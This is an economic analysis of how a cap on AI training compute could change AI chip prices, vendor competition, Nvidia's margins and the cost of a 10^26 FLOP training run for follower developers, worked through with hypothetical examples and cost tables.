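A limit on production can undo the effect of competition. The three vendors together earn $675 million by selling 45,000 chips. If governments let them make only 30,000, the price rises to $40,000 and their combined profit to $900 million, which is what a single seller would earn. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the level of chip production best for slowing AI may not be the one that maximizes producers' profits. But if producers compete, a quota could raise their profits, at buyers' expense.

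### A smaller market supports fewer rivals

Each vendor also has to pay for its chip's design, however many chips it sells. Suppose a design costs $150 million and companies enter the market as long as they can cover this cost. With n vendors, each earns (60 / (n + 1))² million dollars before paying for the design. The last column of the table gives the smallest market in which all n vendors can cover the design cost.

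| Vendors | Price | Profit each before design cost | The same after demand halves | Smallest market, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $900m | $450m | 17% |
| 2 | $30,000 | $400m | $200m | 38% |
| 3 | $25,000 | $225m | $112.5m | 67% |
| 4 | $22,000 | $144m | $72m | 104% |

Three vendors can make money in the original market, but if a fourth entered, all four would lose a little money. After demand halves, three vendors would each lose $37.5 million, so one leaves and the other two earn $50 million each. The fall in demand therefore raises the price of a chip by 20%, from $25,000 to $30,000.

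*Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) studied this relationship in 202 isolated American towns by estimating how many residents a town needs to support one, two, three or more sellers of the same service, such as dentists or plumbers. If competition lowers profits, each additional seller needs more customers than the one before. The second and third sellers accounted for almost all of the increase in competition, while the fourth had little effect. Dentists are very different from chip makers, but the example follows the same pattern, with the price falling by $10,000, then $5,000 and then $3,000 as vendors are added. Going from three vendors to two would therefore harm buyers more than going from five to four.

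Falling demand doesn't always raise prices. *Competition in Large Markets* (Campbell, 2005) shows that when companies enter freely and each is too small to affect the others much, the number of customers doesn't affect prices. Renting out GPUs is closer to that case, so a lot of small cloud companies could close without raising rental prices.

A small fall in demand wouldn't drive out a chip vendor either. In the example, demand has to fall by a third before the market can no longer support three vendors. Even then, a vendor that has already designed its current chip would keep selling it, and would leave only when it had to pay for the next design. Buyers might therefore get a few years of strong competition before prices rose.

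Nvidia's largest rivals also have reasons to stay in the market. Google and Amazon design accelerators partly for their own use, which lets them avoid Nvidia's markup whether or not they sell chips to others. AMD and start-ups depend more on outside customers. A commentary in Fortune (2025) proposed that the industry prepare for an AI slowdown by sharing research and by using subsidized facilities to help smaller companies design and make chips. If such help lowered the design cost in the example to $110 million, three vendors could survive in the smaller market and the price would stay at $25,000.

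### Estimates from existing studies

The example's numbers are hypothetical. No published study appears to model AI chip makers' markups or estimate how limits on training compute would affect hardware prices. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* analyzes compute caps, but for their effect on algorithms rather than prices. It finds that even capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would rule out only about half of the innovations it examined.

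*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, comes closest. It assumes that a small buyer can get any number of H100s for about $30,000 each, but that the cost of each additional unit of computing power rises steeply with world spending, because the chip industry can't expand quickly. If demand fell, the last chip made would therefore cost less to produce. Suppose marginal cost in the single-seller example rises in proportion to output and reaches $10,000 at 30,000 chips. The best price is again $40,000, and halving demand lowers it to about $37,700, so rising costs lead to a price cut of only about 6%.

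Economists also need to know how sensitive buyers are to price, and published assumptions differ widely. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses elasticities between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that electricity and computing are a small part of the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI inference, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile.

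A single seller would never choose a price at which the elasticity was below 1, because it could raise the price and earn more revenue from fewer chips. With several sellers, the elasticity of the whole market can be below 1. In Cournot's model, each seller's margin equals its market share divided by that elasticity. If Nvidia has half of the market and a 75% margin, the elasticity is 0.67. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bottlenecks, puts Nvidia's share at 86%, which would make the elasticity 1.15 at the same margin. Nvidia's margin is therefore consistent with an elasticity below or above 1, depending on how we measure its share. Cournot's model also treats all chips as identical, although accelerators differ.

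### Chips already sold

A chip lasts for years, so a vendor also competes with the chips it has already sold. In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) argued that this competition could destroy a single seller's market power. His example, as VoxEU explains, was a company that owned all the land in the United States. After selling some land at a high price, the owner could profit by selling more at a lower one, and buyers who expected this would wait for the lower price.

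The same could happen to the single vendor. Once it has sold 30,000 chips at $40,000 each, no remaining buyer will pay more than that, and its best price for them is $25,000. A buyer who values a chip at $45,000 gains $5,000 by buying immediately and $20,000 by waiting for the lower price. If enough buyers wait, the vendor has to charge less from the start.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Coase's argument to AI chips. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, each with roughly five times the inference output of the last, so old chips lose value quickly and buyers have a strong reason to wait. The paper attributes Nvidia's continued high margins to scarcity, because buyers lose too much by waiting when capacity is short. A training cap could reduce what buyers lose by waiting, because a developer would no longer have to fear that a rival would use the delay to train a much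 larger model. A company short of chips for paying customers would still lose revenue.

Later research found limits to Coase's argument. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, proved that it fully holds only when marginal cost is constant. If speeding up production raises the marginal cost of a chip, the vendor sells chips more slowly and keeps its price up for longer. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* deals with products that wear out. Their owners have to buy replacements, so the vendor doesn't run out of customers willing to pay a high price.

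Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied a similar market using data on personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel and AMD had to persuade people to give up processors that still worked. The paper's model suggests that this raised prices, because each sale removed a possible future buyer and both companies wanted to protect future sales. In the model, their markup above cost was 58% higher than if they had ignored this effect. The model doesn't address Coase's problem directly, because it holds each company's prices fixed for three months at a time.

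A cap would add to the competition from old chips if AI companies sold or rented out the ones they no longer needed. In the single-seller example, the price stays at $40,000 when demand halves. If owners then offer 5,000 idle chips that are as good as new ones, demand for new chips falls to (60 − p) / 2 thousand and the vendor's most profitable price drops to $35,000. With 10,000 idle chips, it drops to $30,000. The price would not fall in this way if companies kept their idle chips or used them for inference.

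Much older chips can become very cheap. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that used V100s, which are several generations older than the H100, fell in price from about $215 to $50–60 in two years as data centers discarded them. It also warns that the price could rise again if many people started buying them.

Used chips threaten vendors less when electricity is scarce. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with limited power may replace an old chip that still works, because a new one earns several times as much from the same electricity. If a training cap freed up power, old chips could stay in use longer and hold down the price of new ones. A limit on data center power would have the opposite effect.

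### Different prices for different buyers

The example so far assumes that the vendor charges everyone the same price. If it can tell its customers apart and stop them from reselling chips, it can charge $40,000 to the 30,000 buyers who value a chip most and $25,000 to the next 15,000. Suppose a cap then makes all 30,000 of the higher-paying buyers leave. A vendor with a single price would cut it from $40,000 to $25,000 to sell to the remaining buyers. If those buyers were already paying $25,000, their price would not fall.

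Followers could benefit less from a cap if vendors already charge them less than they charge the leaders, as they might for a government with a small budget. In practice, though, the largest buyers tend to get the discounts. A follower that pays more than those buyers could still gain if a slump gave vendors more reason to compete for small orders.

Regulators have asked whether Nvidia gives better prices to customers who use only its technology, according to Tech Policy Press. If it does, Nvidia might respond to weaker demand by offering more of these deals instead of cutting its list price. Only customers that could commit to buying from Nvidia alone would benefit.

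A single buyer could bargain even harder than a group of followers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible "compute reserve", in which a government acquires most or all of the most advanced chips. A vendor with only one large customer would struggle to charge $40,000 for a chip that cost $10,000 to make.

### Parts in a slump

A slump can also lower the unit cost, especially if memory becomes cheaper. If the unit cost falls from $10,000 to $7,000, a single seller's most profitable price drops from $40,000 to $38,500, so buyers get half the saving. With three vendors, the price falls from $25,000 to $22,750, so buyers get three-quarters of it.

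Those results depend on how price sensitivity changes along the demand curve. If the elasticity were 1.33 at every price, a single seller would always charge four times its cost, and the same $3,000 saving would lower the price by $12,000, to $28,000. If the seller passed on the saving dollar for dollar, as Nvidia seems to plan to do with the increase in memory costs, the price would fall to $37,000.

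Packaging prices may not fall as quickly as memory prices, because TSMC does about 90% of packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. If demand falls, TSMC could keep its price and leave capacity idle, as the single vendor does.

Long-term supply contracts can push a vendor to cut its price even if parts don't get cheaper. When a vendor has to pay for memory whether or not it uses it, the memory adds nothing to the cost of making one more chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* describes Nvidia's memory commitments in August 2026.

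Suppose $6,000 of the $10,000 unit cost pays for parts the vendor has already promised to buy. An extra chip then costs it only $4,000, and its most profitable price after demand halves is $37,000. If it had already committed to the whole $10,000, that price would still be $35,000. Three competing vendors that had each committed to the whole $10,000 would charge $17,500, or 30% less than before, because each would try to use up its own parts.

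The vendor could instead store the parts, resell them or pay a penalty to cancel the contract. If it can resell memory for nearly what it paid, the contract hardly affects its chip price. If the slump also lowers memory prices, the vendor recovers less by reselling and has a stronger incentive to make and sell chips.

### Slower development of new chips

A smaller market reduces the reward for designing a better chip, so a pause in AI development could slow improvements in chips. Yet discussions of a pause often assume that chips would keep improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the concern that developers could use better hardware to train much larger models as soon as a pause ended.

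Suppose a new design would cut the single vendor's cost of providing the same computing power from $10,000 to $6,000. Its best price would be $38,000, and its yearly profit would rise by $124 million, from $900 million to $1,024 million. In a market half as large, the gain would be only $62 million. If the vendor needs at least $100 million of extra profit a year to justify the design, it goes ahead only in the larger market, and buyers in the smaller one don't get the lower price.

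Nvidia could still afford to develop new chips after a large fall in sales, because it spends only a small part of its gross profit on research. Continued demand for inference would also make better designs profitable, though more of the improvement might go into chips that are less useful for training.

In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, innovation increased with the size of the market, and did so faster with two competing companies than with one. But a company without rivals innovated more when it had fewer new customers, because it then depended on persuading existing owners to upgrade. A cap could shrink the market and also make upgrades a larger share of sales, so it might slow Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia, which would help Nvidia keep its margin.

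Slower progress could easily cancel a follower's gain from lower margins. If a cap lengthened the doubling time of performance per dollar from 2.5 years to four, a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing power after five years, instead of four times as much. Chip prices would have to be 41% lower to make up the difference. A price cut of that size would reduce a gross margin of 75% to 58%.

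## What lower margins would save a follower

Chips are only part of what a follower pays to train a model, so a 41% cut in chip prices would lower its total bill by much less than 41%. We can work out how much less from the cost of a training run on Nvidia's B200 that uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between the published caps of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

### How many chips the run needs

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the chip's peak speed as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in training. NVIDIA lists 36 × 10¹⁵ for a board of eight B200s, but that figure assumes the chips can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Without that shortcut, each chip again reaches 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At 40% utilization, the run needs

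10²⁶ / (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 31 million GPU-hours,

or about 14,300 chips for 90 days.

An experienced team can reach 40%. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta reached 41% when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. A team that managed only 30% would need 41 million GPU-hours.

Shorter number formats can reduce the GPU-hours that training takes. In Patel and Nishball's tests of the same model, utilization was about 54% in BF16 and 43% in the eight-bit format FP8. But the chip's peak speed is twice as high in FP8, so it did about 1.6 times as much useful work per hour. A follower that could train in FP8 without harming its model would need about 37% fewer GPU-hours.

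### The owner's full bill

A B200 bought for $35,000 and run constantly for four years costs $1.00 an hour, so the chips for this run cost about $31 million. Four years is a reasonable accounting lifetime. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports figures from the server maker Foxconn that imply owners write off their hardware in about that time.

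The chips also need servers, a network and a building. Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 rack with 72 chips at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or about $43,000 per chip. With networking and storage, they put it at $3.9 million, or about $54,000 per chip. If the chip accounts for $35,000, the rest of the server costs about $8,000 and the network and storage about $11,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that buildings, power equipment and land cost $14 billion for each gigawatt of server power. A B200 and its share of the server use 1.71 kilowatts, so its share of these costs is about $24,000. Buildings last much longer than chips, and Epoch AI counts 13% of the buildings' cost each year, including a return on the money invested. Running costs are $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. About two-thirds is electricity at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour,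 and the rest includes maintenance, taxes and data center staff.

| Item | Up-front cost per chip | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $35,000 | $31m |
| Rest of the servers | $8,000 | $7m |
| Networking and storage | $11,000 | $10m |
| Buildings and power equipment | $24,000 | $11m |
| Electricity, maintenance and site staff | – | $5m |
| Total | $78,000 | $64m |

The total is $2.07 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis gives the same figure for a neocloud and $1.73 for the largest cloud companies, which suggests the estimate is about right. But the server prices date from August 2025, before memory became so expensive, and the total depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center, the annual cost is $8.5 billion, but it would be $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

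### The effect of a lower margin

Chips make up 48% of the run's cost, so each 10% cut in their price lowers the total by about 4.8%. The table keeps the B200's production cost at Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 and changes only the chip's margin.

| Margin on the chip | Price | Cost of the run | Change | Cost of the whole cluster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | $35,000 | $64m | none | $1,115m | none |
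| 75% | $25,600 | $56m | −13% | $980m | −12% |
| 60% | $16,000 | $47m | −26% | $843m | −24% |
| 50% | $12,800 | $44m | −31% | $797m | −28% |

If the margin falls to 60%, the chip's price drops by 54%, but the cost of the training run drops by only 26%, or $17 million.

The table leaves out Nvidia's profit on the equipment around its chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein's estimate that Nvidia's gross profit makes up 29% of spending on building AI data centers. At the 70% margin Bernstein assumes, Nvidia would earn about that much from GPUs and CPUs alone, which account for 39% and 3% of spending. Nvidia also receives part of the 13% spent on networking.

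Suppose Nvidia sells half of the other server parts, networking and storage in the worked bill, at a gross margin of 70%. If that margin also fell to 50%, the cost of the run would fall by 36% instead of 31%.

Bernstein's own calculation gives a smaller saving. In it, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks if they used custom chips with a margin of about 50%, which is equivalent to a 16% cut in the price of each rack. The B200 example gives a larger saving mainly because it starts from an 82% margin on the chip.

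### Experiments and researchers

The $64 million pays for one successful run. Patel and Nishball stress that a developer also has to pay for many experiments and its researchers. At MiniMax, final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending. A follower with the same ratio would spend about $283 million on compute in total, and a margin of 60% would save it $74 million if it owned its chips and kept them busy. At Z.ai's ratio of about 12%, the total would be $520 million and the saving $136 million.

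Salaries don't fall with chip prices. If 100 researchers cost $500,000 each for a year, the follower with MiniMax's ratio would spend $333 million in total, and the same cut in Nvidia's margin would save it 22% instead of 26%.

A follower can also save by learning from the leaders. It may run fewer failed experiments, and it can use software that others have already improved. In Patel and Nishball's tests with GPT-3, a 2020 model, on H100s, better software alone raised utilization from 34% to 54% during 2024. That cut the GPU-hours needed by 37%, which is more than the bill would fall if Nvidia's chip margin dropped to 50%. In August 2025, by contrast, nobody had yet completed a very large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the racks were still unreliable. Leaders that buy a new system early have to deal with such problems, while a follower that buys it a year later may avoid most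 of them.

### Buying a cluster for one run

A government that insists on owning its hardware would pay $500 million for the chips and about $1.1 billion for the whole cluster. The run would use only 6% of the chips' four-year life. A 60% margin would save this buyer $271 million up front, compared with $17 million for an owner that has other work for the chips.

The follower could save more by training slowly. Over a full year instead of 90 days, the same run would need about 3,500 chips, a quarter as many, and the cluster would cost $275 million instead of $1.1 billion. The cost per GPU-hour wouldn't change. A training cap makes this more attractive because the leaders can't train with more computation in the meantime.

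Some national projects are already much larger than this. Noetra Corp., a company in Japan, is working with NVIDIA on a national AI data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. At 40% utilization in BF16, the GPUs could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than nine months. Every $10,000 off the price of a Rubin GPU would save a project of this size $275 million.

### Renting the same chips

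The run costs $241 million at $7.80 an hour, the average B200 rent that Signal65 found for July 2026. That is almost four times what it costs an owner with steady work for its chips. SpaceX's November price of $10–12 an hour for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips would raise the cost to $309–370 million.

The run would cost $80 million at SemiAnalysis' much lower retail rate of $2.60 an hour for the B200. That rate comes from a cost model, so a follower may not have found such a price during the 2026 shortage. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the cost of owning each chip in the newer rack system at $1.86 an hour at the largest cloud companies' volumes, and the retail rate at $4.00.

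If Nvidia's chip margin fell to 60%, a cloud company would save $0.54 per GPU-hour on new B200s. The table shows how this would affect a renter.

| Case | Rent per hour | Cost of the run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 rent | $7.80 | $241m | none |
| Chip margin of 60%, cloud companies keep the saving | $7.80 | $241m | none |
| Chip margin of 60%, cloud companies pass it on | $7.26 | $224m | −7% |
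| No change in chip price, rent falls to $2.60 | $2.60 | $80m | −67% |
| Rent falls to $2.60 and then by the full saving | $2.06 | $64m | −74% |

Cloud companies don't have to lower rents when chips get cheaper. If customers want more chips than they can find, a cloud company can buy a B200 for $16,000 and charge the same rent as before. Rents fall when cloud companies compete for customers, usually after they have added capacity. Cheaper chips encourage them to add more, but this won't lower rents if Nvidia's suppliers can't make more chips. A renter would therefore gain much more from a surplus of chips than from a lower margin at Nvidia.

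Renting is still cheaper for a single run. The rent would exceed the cost of buying and running the cluster after about 14 months of constant use at $7.80 an hour, or almost four years at $2.60. A follower that buys the cluster for one run can recover part of the cost by renting out the chips afterward, but it takes the risk that rents will fall.

### Smaller and larger runs

The bill grows in proportion to the run, as long as utilization stays the same. These figures leave out experiments and researchers.

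| Run | Owner's cost | Saving at a 60% chip margin | Rent at $7.80 | Chips to buy for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $0.64m | $0.17m | $2.4m | $5m |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $6.4m | $1.7m | $24m | $50m |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $64m | $17m | $241m | $500m |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $640m | $167m | $2.4bn | $5bn |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's proposal, the owner's saving would pay one engineer for about four months. Skilled staff, good data and permission to train would matter far more than Nvidia's margin. At 10²⁷ FLOP, buying the chips for a 90-day run would cost $2.7 billion less, which could decide whether a smaller state goes ahead.

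MIRI's estimate of 280,000 H100-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the 309,000 B200-hours used here, although the B200 is more than twice as fast. MIRI's figure implies that each H100 does useful work at about its full advertised BF16 speed, or about half its FP8 speed. At 40% utilization in BF16, the run would need about 700,000 H100-hours.

### Waiting for better chips

Ordinary progress in chips can save a follower as much as a large cut in Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI finds that the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the chips needed for a given training run cost 33% less after one year and 55% less after two.

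| Change | Cost of chips for the run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip margin falls to 75% | $23m | $56m |
| One year of progress | $21m | $43–54m |
| Chip margin falls to 60% | $14m | $47m |
| Two years of progress | $14m | $29–47m |
| Chip margin falls to 50% | $11m | $44m |

A lower margin makes only the chip cheaper. With a faster chip, a run also needs fewer servers and less building space and electricity. The higher figure in each range assumes progress lowers only chip costs, and the lower figure assumes all the other costs fall at the same rate.

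The change from the H100 to the GB200 suggests that the saving is closer to the lower figure. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB200's chip cost per operation was 43% lower than the H100's at its 2025 price. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, and its peak speed is about 2.5 times as high. If both chips reach the same utilization, the full cost per operation falls by about 37%, nearly as much as the chip cost does.

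Performance per dollar improves unevenly, so a follower can't count on a saving every year. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. At the slower long-run rate, where it doubles every 2.5 years, matching the effect of a 60% margin on chip costs would take 2.8 years instead of two.

How much a follower gains from Rubin GPUs may depend on the number format it uses for training. A Rubin GPU can perform up to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in BF16, according to NVIDIA. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price of $55,000, that is only 13% more per dollar than a B200 at $35,000. In FP8, Rubin offers about 2.5 times as much per dollar as the B200. NVIDIA also projects that training a large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s, but that depends on much faster calculation in a four-bit format. A follower whose training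 method needs 16-bit numbers would gain little by waiting for Rubin.

If a cap cut Nvidia's chip margin to 60% but also delayed progress by two years, a follower would pay about the same for chips as without the cap, and more for servers, buildings and electricity.
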